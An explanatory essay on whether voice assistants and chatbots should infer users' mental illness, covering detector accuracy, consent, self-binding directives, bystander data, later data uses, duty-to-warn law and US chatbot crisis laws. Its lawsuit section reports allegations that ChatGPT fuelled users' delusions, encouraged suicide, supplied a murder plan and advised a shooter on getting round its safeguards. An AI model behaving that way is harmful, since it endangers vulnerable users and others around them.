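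The monitoring listed for the Danish trials did not include voice analysis, though MONARCA II and RADMIS collected patients' own ratings and automatically recorded their steps, location and phone use. A voice assistant would probably have worse information, since the group's personal voice models detected mania with an AUC of only 0.66. It might still help patients who stop rating themselves honestly as they become manic, or people who have no nurse. Those are reasons to run a trial of voice alerts, but the existing trials give little reason to expect a large benefit.

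Crisis-Message Detector 1, the program that scanned patients' messages at a telehealth company, got better results on an easier task. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. It first searched for crisis-related terms, then used a statistical model to score the messages that contained them. In October 2022 it processed 102,471 messages, about 0.5% of them from people in crisis. It caught about 98% of those, and roughly two in three of its flags were right. It could be right so often despite the low base rate because people had written about the danger explicitly. Some of the messages it missed used phrases that weren't on its list, such as "tired of being alive".

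The reported fall in waiting times compares two different measures. The nine hours before the program was an average, while the 13 minutes or less afterwards is a daily median, which a few very long waits hardly affect. This difference is unlikely to explain most of such a large drop. Specialists usually looked at a flagged message within a minute. The researchers did not measure whether patients avoided hospital or survived more often. Because the program depended on explicit written messages, its success does not show that a flag based on tone would help.

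Clairity, an app used in more than 80 schools across Cincinnati, transcribed counselling sessions and analysed them for signs of suicide risk. Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025) reports on records from 65 school districts and interviews with clinicians. None of the schools that had used the app had data showing that it prevented suicide. A study funded by the developer, Clarigent Health, found that the software could identify signs of poor mental health, but the newspaper found no independent evidence for this.

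Schools may not have kept the right records, so the lack of data doesn't prove that Clairity never helped a child. A juvenile court stopped using it after two years because of technical problems, and the company appears to have closed in early 2025. The app analysed what young people said in a session with a counsellor, so its results would be weak evidence about tone in any case.

### Sending help without asking

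In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts that suggested a risk of suicide. Staff reviewed the posts and could ask local emergency services to visit the user, who had not signed up for this. The programme worked mainly from what people posted, and so did Samaritans Radar, the app that emailed people about worrying tweets. Samaritans suspended the app within two weeks of its launch after widespread objections, too soon to show whether the emails saved anyone.

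OpenAI now refers some cases to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports the three-month total and notes that the company gave no baseline. The referrals concerned violence rather than illness. The count also doesn't show whether the police prevented an attack, found nothing or frightened someone who was writing fiction.

The same gap makes police welfare checks hard to judge. An officer who reaches someone after an overdose may save their life. Officers have also injured and killed people they were sent to check on, and a visit from armed strangers could confirm the fears of someone with paranoid delusions. To compare these outcomes, researchers would need to follow every check that software prompted, including checks on people who were well.

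Emergency services can at least act on an explicit message. If a user says they have taken a bottle of pills, a dispatcher knows to send an ambulance and the crew knows what to look for. If an assistant reports only that someone sounds manic, the officer at the door has nothing to check except how that person behaves when woken by police.

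## Whether consent can be real: illness, other people in the room and later uses of the data

Responses to a flag, including police visits, are easier to defend if the user asked for them while well, so a great deal depends on whether users can give real consent. According to *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* (Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues, 2022), consent in medicine requires that patients receive full disclosure, understand it and agree voluntarily. *Listening to the Mind*, a review of vocal biomarkers, adds that people must be able to revoke their consent. An assistant that listens every day has trouble meeting each of these four requirements.

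### Consent to a device that listens every day

In *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?*, Simon, Evans and colleagues (2022), legal scholars at Harvard and the University of Florida, imagine a case set in 2030. Janice, who is 77 and lives alone, has a smart speaker that her daughter Maggie bought for her. The speaker checks Janice's speech for signs of cognitive decline and sends alerts to Maggie. The paper does not cover psychiatric illness, but an assistant that listened for depression would raise most of the same problems.

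In a clinic, Janice would know that a doctor was assessing her, and she could refuse. At home, she would probably get a long agreement to click through, and few people read these. In one case, 22,000 people unknowingly agreed to 1,000 hours of community service when they signed up for a company's Wi-Fi. Even a careful reader could not learn everything from the agreement, because a later software update may change what the device collects. For a depression detector, the company should also disclose the error rate. If the software were as accurate as Kintsugi's model, the company would have to tell ordinary users that about four in five flags would be wrong.

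Disclosing what monitoring involves is easier than making sure people understand it. In a review of 65 articles, *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026) point out that people cannot know in advance which events they will want to keep private. For example, a man who turns on monitoring in January does not know that his marriage will break down in May.

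For *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* (2026), Yuhan, Swain and colleagues interviewed representatives of 11 companies. One company wanted a short consent form, its data protection officer wanted a long one, and they compromised. Yuhan and colleagues worry that short forms sacrifice understanding, but long forms don't properly inform people who don't finish them. Simon and colleagues suggest that devices should explain their functions much as a doctor explains a procedure. A voice assistant could do this well and answer questions, though the company would be describing its own product to a customer it wants to keep.

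Consent is less free when a company bundles its features. Janice may want music and weather forecasts but not cognitive monitoring, and she may have to accept all of them or none. The pressure is greater at work. One company that Yuhan and colleagues interviewed screens for conditions such as depression as a mandatory part of occupational health checks. The paper's table lists no consent form for this company, but the company's representative described a one-page notice after which people "give us consent". Employees who have to undergo the check are not free to refuse, whichever account is accurate.

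A person's ability to withdraw consent depends on others recognising the refusal. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* describes a person with dementia who kept unplugging the device. A carer thought the person either did not recognise it or considered it a fire risk, but the researchers note that the person may have wanted to stop using it. An assistant that treated refusals as symptoms would make such refusals more likely to be missed.

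Simon and colleagues also describe a paradox. Janice can give valid consent only before her mind declines, but the decline may already have begun when she buys the speaker. People with bipolar disorder are in a better position because, between episodes, most regain the ability to decide and can review their choice each time.

### Agreeing to a recording and agreeing to a diagnosis

Someone who gives blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to an HIV test on the same sample. Similarly, a user who asks for jazz has chosen to reveal a taste in music, but has not agreed to let a detector infer their mental state from the request. The inference is a claim about them that they never made and may not believe.

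Loch and colleagues argue that mental illness has had a kind of natural privacy. A clinician may suspect it from someone's appearance or manner, but can confirm it only if the person agrees to talk. Software can get around this by analysing material that people didn't produce for a psychiatrist. In one study they describe, a program used Facebook messages and images from 223 people to distinguish people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, people with mood disorders and healthy volunteers. It could do so more than a year before the patients first went into hospital, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.77.

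The same change of purpose can happen in a doctor's office. Yuhan and colleagues report that the company Canary Speech has worked with Microsoft to add vocal biomarkers to Dragon Copilot, which listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. A patient who agrees to the note-taking has not agreed to a mental health screen, so the clinic should ask about the screen separately.

Asking separately is practical. In 2022 Chang told a reporter that patients were asked before Kintsugi's software analysed their voices, and that about 80% agreed, according to Axios' *"Voice biomarker" tech analyzes your voice for signs of depression*. If that figure is right, running the software without asking would have gone against the wishes of about one patient in five. Chang's 2025 slides for the FDA's advisers did not mention permission.

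Some people would rather not know what a detector found. Loch and colleagues count not knowing among a patient's rights, and patients can have good reasons to choose it. About 76% of people who meet the criteria for being at high risk of psychosis never develop a psychotic disorder, so a warning would give many of them a frightening label for an illness they will never have. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research* reports a similar tension over whether to tell people their risk of dementia.

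To respect a user's wish not to know, an assistant would have to ask before it assessed anyone, because asking "Would you like to know what I've noticed?" afterwards reveals that it has noticed something. The user should also be able to refuse the assessment, since someone who only turns off the notifications still has a psychiatric score on a company's server. Some people who refuse will be ill and will miss a useful warning, but doctors accept the same risk when a patient declines a test.

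### Elena's two instructions

Elena, who has bipolar disorder, has had three manic episodes and lost a job because of one of them. In March, while well, she asks her voice assistant to message her sister Sofia if Elena ever sounds manic. Sofia agrees, as a contact must in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. At one o'clock one morning in June, Elena is talking fast about a business she wants to start, and the software flags her speech. The assistant tells her it is about to message Sofia. "No," she says. "Stop listening to me, and leave my sister out of it. We're not speaking."

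A similar conflict has happened with clinicians rather than software. Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026), in *Ulysses looks back*, present what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, wrote in 2021 that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic", and that she wanted professionals to act on this even if she objected. When she became manic, she rejected the plan, and clinicians detained her. Almost a year later, after recovering, she said clinicians should follow the wishes she had expressed when well, and she kept the self-binding part of the plan.

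Elena's past episodes support her March instruction. She knows from them that she may refuse help just when she needs it, and a plan that lapses as soon as she refuses would be useless. Most supporters of self-binding in the survey by Gergel and colleagues reasoned the same way. In *Using Ulysses Contracts to prevent patients from spiralling into relapse*, Standing (2019) describes a friend with bipolar disorder who showed recognisable signs before each relapse, then made decisions that the friend later regretted. If Elena is showing early signs now, a message tonight might prevent a stay in hospital. It would also intrude much less than the detention Jessica asked for.

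The first argument for following the June instruction is that Elena may be well. Healthy people also start businesses and fall out with their sisters. Even if an episode is beginning, she may still have capacity, meaning that she can understand and weigh this particular decision. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent. A competent adult normally has the right to change her mind.

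Her circumstances may also have changed. Jessica, for example, replaced her crisis contacts after a bereavement. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Swiss law lets doctors depart from an advance directive if they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's current wishes, but they must record why. A quarrel with Sofia would seem to be grounds for such doubt. Dutch law gives more weight to the earlier choice and has provided for self-binding directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

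The dispute is mainly about whether Elena has lost capacity. Most survey respondents, whichever side they took, seemed to assume that only a loss of capacity could justify overriding someone. At best, a voice flag shows that Elena sounds as she did during an earlier episode; it does not measure her capacity.

In England, two doctors and a specially approved professional must agree before someone can be detained as Jessica was. In Jessica's case, they had to consider her objection that she had been depressed when she wrote her plan, which was plausible because low mood had interrupted the drafting. They settled the question using her file, which contained her later note that her thinking had cleared, her description of how she behaves when manic, and a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity at the time. Elena's assistant has only one sentence from March and a score. In the directive that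 Gergel and Owen describe, early warning signs lead to an assessment by people, who then decide what to do.

The score is weak evidence. With personal models like those in the larger Danish study, only about 5% of flags would be right. Elena's order to stop is also evidence if she is more likely to give it when manic. Suppose she is four times as likely to give it then, and that the order and the flag are independent pieces of evidence. The chance that she is manic would rise from 5% to about 17%. With a much better detector, whose flags were right 20% of the time, it would still rise to only about 50%.

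An uncertain flag therefore cannot justify ignoring what she says. But she has given two orders, and the assistant can treat them differently. It should stop listening at once, because no user could trust it to stop when told if it continued in secret.

Whether the assistant may send one last message depends on what Elena arranged in March. She asked for an alert but never asked the assistant to override her, so it should obey her June order. She could have added a clause telling it to send a message if she turned the monitoring off, such as "Elena has turned off the monitoring she set up in March, and wanted you to know if she did." That message would be true whether or not she was manic, and Sofia, who knows her, could decide what to do.

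The clause would still lead the assistant to disobey an explicit order, and it could do harm if Elena were well and Sofia were controlling. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) reports a recommendation to draw up such directives with a neutral party present. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that in Germany a member of the treatment team also signs them. An app could copy both practices, though they take time. In the project that produced Jessica's plan, drafting a plan took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 with a clinician. Elena would also need a way to cancel the clause, perhaps with a delay of a few days, but no single length of delay would suit both a well person who wants to leave and a person whose episode lasts for months.

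If Elena had a full written plan, her assistant could help without inferring anything, by keeping the plan and giving it to any doctor she or Sofia named. Jessica had a plan, but at least 13 health professionals dealt with her during her crisis and only two referred to it when deciding on treatment.

### Other people in the room

Simon and colleagues use "bycatching", from the fishing term for unintended catch, to mean collecting data about people the device was not meant to monitor. In their story, the speaker records Janice's carer shouting at her, followed by loud bangs. Maggie suspects abuse and now has some evidence, though the recording also fits the carer's explanation that she was preventing a fall. Most people would be glad that Maggie heard it, but the same microphone might also record the carer talking to a lawyer on the phone.

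Bycatching can also produce a medical finding about the wrong person. If Janice had a roommate whose memory was failing, the smart speaker might attribute the decline to Janice and block her bank transfers. Janice might also read a report on her roommate's health that the roommate never agreed to. If the device inferred mental state, a visiting brother's manic speech could become part of his sister's record.

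Malo and colleagues consider it unfeasible to get consent from everyone within range of the device. Asking can also reveal the user's illness. If Elena tells her dinner guests that the speaker listens for signs of mania, she also tells them that she has bipolar disorder. A notice that the device "analyses voices" would protect her but would not give the guests enough information to decide whether to consent.

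The best technical way to protect guests is to analyse only the voice of the person who signed up, as Amazon's Halo band was meant to do. But the software must process a guest's voice at least briefly to tell that it belongs to someone else, and it will sometimes be wrong. Removing the guest's half of a conversation may not be enough either, since Elena's replies can reveal what her friend said about a divorce.

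Children need more protection than adult guests because they cannot avoid the device by going home. A parent can consent for a small child, but a 15-year-old may have good reasons to keep her moods from the parent who controls the account. Simon and colleagues recommend a visible sign that monitoring is on, with regular chances to turn it off. This would help adults who know what the sign means, but a child who notices it may not have the authority to turn the monitoring off.

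### Who might use the data later

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, supports people in distress by text message. In 2022 Politico reported that the nonprofit had passed data from these conversations to Loris.ai, a company that made customer service software. Loris had promised the nonprofit a share of its revenue, the nonprofit owned part of Loris, and the two had shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half, according to Silicon Republic.

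People who texted Crisis Text Line had agreed to data collection and could read how it shared data, The Verge Today notes. They were in crisis when they agreed. The nonprofit said it had removed identifying details, but the article quotes the objection that no such technique or terms of service "can resolve that ethical violation". Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports that Crisis Text Line ended the data-sharing arrangement within about a week of the Politico story.

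Crisis Text Line had also defended its commercial data sharing by citing praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a watchdog. The watchdog replied that it had discussed sharing data with academic researchers and knew nothing of the commercial arrangement, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company*.

Voice screening has already reached some of the institutions that worry privacy advocates. Axios reported in 2022 that insurers and hospitals were installing it on phone calls, with patients' explicit permission, to refer people for help, and that employers were interested in using it on staff help lines. The article describes no insurer that used a score against a customer. But an insurer that learns a caller may be depressed has a financial reason to keep that information, and the caller would struggle to find out whether it had.

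Data can also outlast the company that collected it. The Cincinnati Enquirer found that the developer of Clairity, the app for school counselling sessions, had vacated its office and that its website was offline. A former pupil who wanted a recording deleted might not have known whom to ask. Kintsugi made its voice models public, so anyone with the technical skill can now run them on an old voicemail or podcast, whatever the speaker agreed to at the time.

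Courts could also use the data, as the order for Echo recordings in the New Hampshire murder case showed. Malo and colleagues mention that voice data could appear in divorce cases. Simon and colleagues warn that in the United States, things a person says to an assistant could become evidence for guardianship, which can take away the right to vote, manage property or choose where to live. A guardianship based on inaccurate data can be costly and difficult to reverse.

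### Speaking freely while a device listens

If people expect later uses of their data, they may become more careful about what they say. *AI Consent Futures* (Wilcox, 2023) describes interviews with 16 American doctors about software that would record appointments and help write the notes. The doctors feared that patients would hold back important information. They also worried that the software would record a joke as a serious statement, which might make a patient lose access to a service, and that a record of domestic violence could put a patient in danger.

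These were doctors' predictions, not measurements of what patients did. The reaction to Samaritans Radar is closer to direct evidence, since some Twitter users with mental health problems reportedly stopped posting, but their posts were public. Neither case shows how many people would stop confiding in an assistant at home. A company could begin to find out by comparing what consenting users say before and after they turn monitoring on.

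Frequent reminders that the device is listening keep users informed, but they may make people guard their tone, which would make the detector less accurate. Hidden monitoring would avoid that problem, but users would not have consented to it. A compromise is to analyse speech only when the user starts a check-in, perhaps once a week. One article in the review by Malo and colleagues suggests that having to interact with a device can make people feel less watched. But someone who is becoming manic may skip the check-in.

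Surveys suggest that many people would accept some monitoring and that a sizeable minority would not. *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis* reports responses from 309 people. Of these, 42.7% were comfortable with university researchers passively collecting data on their feelings, behaviour, health or whereabouts, and 23.6% were uncomfortable. The rest were unsure or did not answer. Slightly fewer people were uncomfortable sharing such data with their care team (19.4%).

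The British public is more willing to let health services share data. *Public opinion on sharing data from health services* (Jones, Nelder and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 29,275 people, 40% of whom had experienced a mental health condition. About 76% supported sharing identifiable records for a patient's direct care without explicit consent, and 20% opposed it. Anyone in the UK could take part, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about the subject.

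These results offer little support to a company that makes voice assistants, because respondents were judging researchers and health services. Answers to a short survey may also change with more thought. In *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, researchers explained the idea to people with psychosis and then interviewed them at length. They note that people's views can shift during an interview as they consider new risks and benefits. Someone who taps "agree" while setting up a speaker has not had the chance to weigh these.

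### What safeguards can and cannot fix

Processing speech on the device is the strongest technical safeguard. If a phone analyses the audio and then deletes it, the company has no recording to sell or lose. The company can still improve its software through federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes. But the result of the analysis may be more sensitive than the recording. A violent partner who picks up the phone and sees "possible depression" could use that against its owner, even though the recording has been deleted.

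Removing names offers less protection. *ParaCalib* treated its recordings as potentially identifiable even though the suppliers had already removed direct identifiers. One company's representative told Yuhan and colleagues that disguising a voice would make it useless for analysis. Deletion works better if it covers scores as well as audio. But it cannot make Sofia forget a message or retrieve a file that a court already has.

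Asking for consent to each purpose separately would solve the problem of bundled features. A user could allow the assistant to adapt its tone but not to store a score, or allow alerts to a sister but not research. At least one company in the interviews by Yuhan and colleagues already uses separate tick boxes. Mouchabac and colleagues would let patients make similar choices with a clinician, who could notice if they had misunderstood one. Without that help, users may skip a long list of choices just as they skipped the agreement it replaced. Separate boxes also don't help an employee whose manager expects them to tick every one.

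A ban on secondary use would protect that employee, because the employer could not lawfully use the score even if the employee had signed. Data protection and biometric laws already set some limits of this kind. A ban would be hard to enforce against an assistant that responds to a user's mood without recording a score. It would also prevent some choices people might want to make, such as giving an insurer their results in return for free therapy.

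## Whether the ability to detect creates a duty to act

A user's consent can permit a company to assess their mental state, but it doesn't oblige the company to do so or determine what the company owes a user who seems ill. Some supporters of inference think a company that can notice a crisis has no right to ignore it. Whether they are right depends on what the company has noticed and what they want it to do.

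### Three duties and three triggers

Suppose a man tells his voice assistant that his neighbours are poisoning him. The company has a duty not to make him worse, which it breaches if the assistant agrees and helps him plan revenge. It might also have a duty to offer him help, such as a crisis line number. A duty to tell someone else would go further and require the company to contact his wife, his doctor, the police or the neighbours.

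A company can meet one of these duties and still face blame over another. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Repeated offers of help, if made, do not answer the complaint that the company should have called the police, or the charge that ChatGPT made things worse. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes magazine reports that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on getting round its safeguards.

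The evidence that prompts a company to act can also vary. One user says, "I'm going to take all my pills tonight." Another mentions over several weeks that she sleeps three hours a night, has borrowed a lot of money and gets messages from the radio, though no single remark would alarm a listener. A third only sounds flat while asking for the weather. The company knows what danger the first user faces, and the assistant can at least ask the second about what she has mentioned, but for the third the company has only a score based on tone.

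### From capability to duty

The argument that a company must act because it can detect illness has five premises:

1. The company can detect that a user is ill or in danger.
2. The detection is reliable enough to act on.
3. An effective response exists.
4. The response does less harm than good.
5. The company has a relationship with the user that carries a duty to act.

In the first premise, "can detect" might mean that the company already runs a detector or that it could build one. If being able to build one were enough, any company with a capable language model would have to screen its users for every condition the model could detect, from depression to dementia, which few people would accept. The argument is more plausible if it covers only what a company already detects, but then a company can avoid the duty by never building a detector.

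The second premise holds best for explicit statements. Crisis-Message Detector 1, which looked for written signs of danger, was usually right. But if voice checks screened the public, about four in five depression flags and nearly all mania flags would be wrong, so a duty to act on every flag would mostly mean bothering people who are well.

Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on how the assistant responds. Offering a helpline number is a small burden on the user, so it needs little proof of benefit. Telling someone else can damage a relationship or bring armed police to the door, and no trial has shown that alerts based on voice help anyone. If a user threatens to kill a named person, warning that person is easier to justify without such a trial, because they can leave home or ask for protection.

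The philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, because the rescuer would only get their clothes wet. A flag from a voice assistant is weaker evidence of danger, like a distant splash where four in five splashes come from people swimming. It may justify checking on the speaker, but not calling an ambulance.

A company has a duty not to make its users worse, whether or not it can tell who is ill, because it owes them reasonable care in designing its product. The tests by Aquilina and colleagues suggest that it can do much of what this duty requires by making its ordinary replies safe for everyone.

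### Therapists, strangers and rescuers

The fifth premise is mainly a legal question. French and German law punish some failures to help, but in most of the United States, a passer-by who sees a stranger drowning has no legal duty to help, even if the rescue would be easy. American courts make exceptions for certain relationships, such as those between a hotel and its guests or a school and its pupils, partly because one side depends on the other for safety.

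The best-known exception for mental health comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police.

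Even if a court treated a voice assistant as a therapist, this ruling would rarely apply to inference from tone. The psychologist believed Poddar had schizophrenia, but the duty arose from the danger to Tarasoff, not from the diagnosis. California has since limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The speed and volume of someone's speech do not communicate such a threat or identify a victim.

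The ruling also concerns danger to others, whereas a depressed user is more likely to harm themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a patient who later killed herself. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that church counsellors who were not licensed therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. A chatbot company could argue that its product is closer to the church counsellors. Plaintiffs could reply that the company, unlike a church, sells conversation to hundreds of millions of people and profits when they keep talking.

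A duty can also arise when someone starts to help. If a swimmer starts to rescue a drowning man, and others on the beach stay put because they think the swimmer will save him, the swimmer may be liable for carelessly giving up. OpenAI's alerts to parents could create a similar duty, because a parent who relies on them may check on a child less often. A company that advertised an assistant that listens for depression would likewise take on a duty that a company offering only timers and music does not have.

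### What plaintiffs say OpenAI knew

According to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers by early September 2026, including 30 newly filed over Tumbler Ridge. Some claims involve a danger that a person at the company knew about, others a danger that its software had flagged, and others a danger that the user had mentioned only to the chatbot.

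In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI staff knew about the shooter's conversations. British Columbia's government, which sued on 21 September 2026, alleges that members of the company's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that this allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting. That will be hard to prove, since a call in June 2025 would have come about eight months before the attack. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but that doesn't establish that the law required him to.

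The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, the company had the information in its systems even if no employee read it.

Other plaintiffs point to what users told the chatbot. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a Californian with bipolar disorder says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), which appears to cover the same case, reports the allegation that the chatbot also encouraged his manic thinking. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a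 plan to murder him.

A Canadian mother also sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These plaintiffs mainly accuse the company of worsening users' mental state or failing to respond to them, so they can win without showing that it should have told anyone else.

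In a motion that became public on 7 December 2026, OpenAI argued that it does not have the duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

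The Tumbler Ridge cases may end without a ruling on whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had already filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September. The company also argues that another court would be more suitable. If Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agrees, she need not decide the question of duty.

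On 3 December Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep the shooter's chats sealed. If the Act doesn't apply, companies would have one less legal reason not to report a dangerous conversation.

The reported claims in these suits do not depend on how anyone sounded, but the rulings could affect voice assistants. If a court decides that a company knows whatever its software has processed, plaintiffs could argue that a company whose model processes audio knows that a user was crying.

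### Laws that require crisis protocols

Legislators have moved faster than the courts. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states in 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 laws that states had passed by the start of September. All 12 require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. On 10 September, California added another, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

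| Law | Status | What triggers it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect this, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| California's SB 243 | In force | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service, publish its protocol and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals |
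| Hawaii's law | In force | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon | Take effect in 2027 | The same, with extra rules for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Refer the user, then take further steps if the signs are repeated or severe |
| Laws in six other states | Take effect in 2027 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service |
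| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed in September 2026 | A child makes a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or the company knows the child has self-harmed | Notify a parent |

Most of these laws make the duty to offer help a legal requirement. Adam's Law also requires companies to tell a child's parents, but no one else. The further steps required in the other states need not involve another person. In Oregon, for example, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral, the company must use clinical best practices to decide how the AI itself should intervene.

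The penalties give companies a reason to take the rules seriously. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an injured person can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that under Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported, companies could also face liability for failing to act.

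None of these laws appears to require a company to infer illness from tone. Several cover spoken conversation, and five states' laws apply to bots that simulate human conversation through text, audio or video. But the trigger is what users express about suicide or self-harm, and it would be hard to argue that someone expresses suicidal thoughts by asking for the weather in a flat voice. Some of the protocols must also cover a severe emotional crisis, which sobbing might indicate. Depression or mania without talk of self-harm would not normally trigger any of the 12.

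New York's law comes closest to mentioning voice inference. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include "voice emotion AI", and lists them among the technologies an AI companion may use. However, the crisis duty in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) depends on what the user expresses. To count as a companion, a system must also remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that asked "You sound low, is everything all right?" could therefore fall under the law, while one that silently recorded a score for low mood might not.

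SB 243 has a similar effect on smart speakers. It exempts a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant if the assistant neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces replies likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker that only sets timers would qualify, but one that remembered a user's low mood from last week and asked about it probably would not. The exemption does not cover assistants on phones. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters after amendments exempted smart speakers and replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

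Legislators also moved away from inference while drafting Adam's Law. An earlier version, described in another analysis for the California Legislature, would have required companies to notify parents within 12 hours if a child's account showed a "substantial risk" of harm. A company might have met that test by inferring risk from a child's behaviour or voice. A release from the California State Senate describes the narrower trigger in the table. The law also requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). Determining age would be difficult on a shared speaker, because live voice systems have done badly at recognising it.

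### Incentives to look away or to report too much

OpenAI's position in the two shooting cases suggests why a company might prefer not to look for warning signs. OpenAI can say that it did not know what the Florida gunman planned, but it cannot deny that its staff flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Even its 500 recommendations of professional help, which it cites in its defence, could help plaintiffs argue that it knew something was wrong. Lawyers may advise a company to flag fewer users if its flags become evidence against it.

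Public reporting can have the same effect. An earlier version of SB 243 would have made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company with a sensitive detector would have reported more cases than a company with a poor one, and might have looked more dangerous. The final law makes companies report the number of referrals instead, which at least measures something they did. But neither number shows how many people in danger a company missed.

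US law on images of child sexual abuse offers a precedent. Online services must report such images once they know about them, but they do not have to search for them. In 2023 Apple filed fewer than 300 reports and Facebook more than 17 million. The companies offer different services, so the gap does not measure their diligence, but it shows how much the number of reports can depend on whether a company searches.

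If the law instead punishes a failure to detect, companies have a reason to report too much. Suppose a company loses $5 million when a case it didn't report ends in a death, and spends $50 in staff time on each unnecessary report. It will save money by reporting anyone whose chance of dying is above about 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but a large gap between the two costs is realistic, because most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the person who receives the unwanted police visit.

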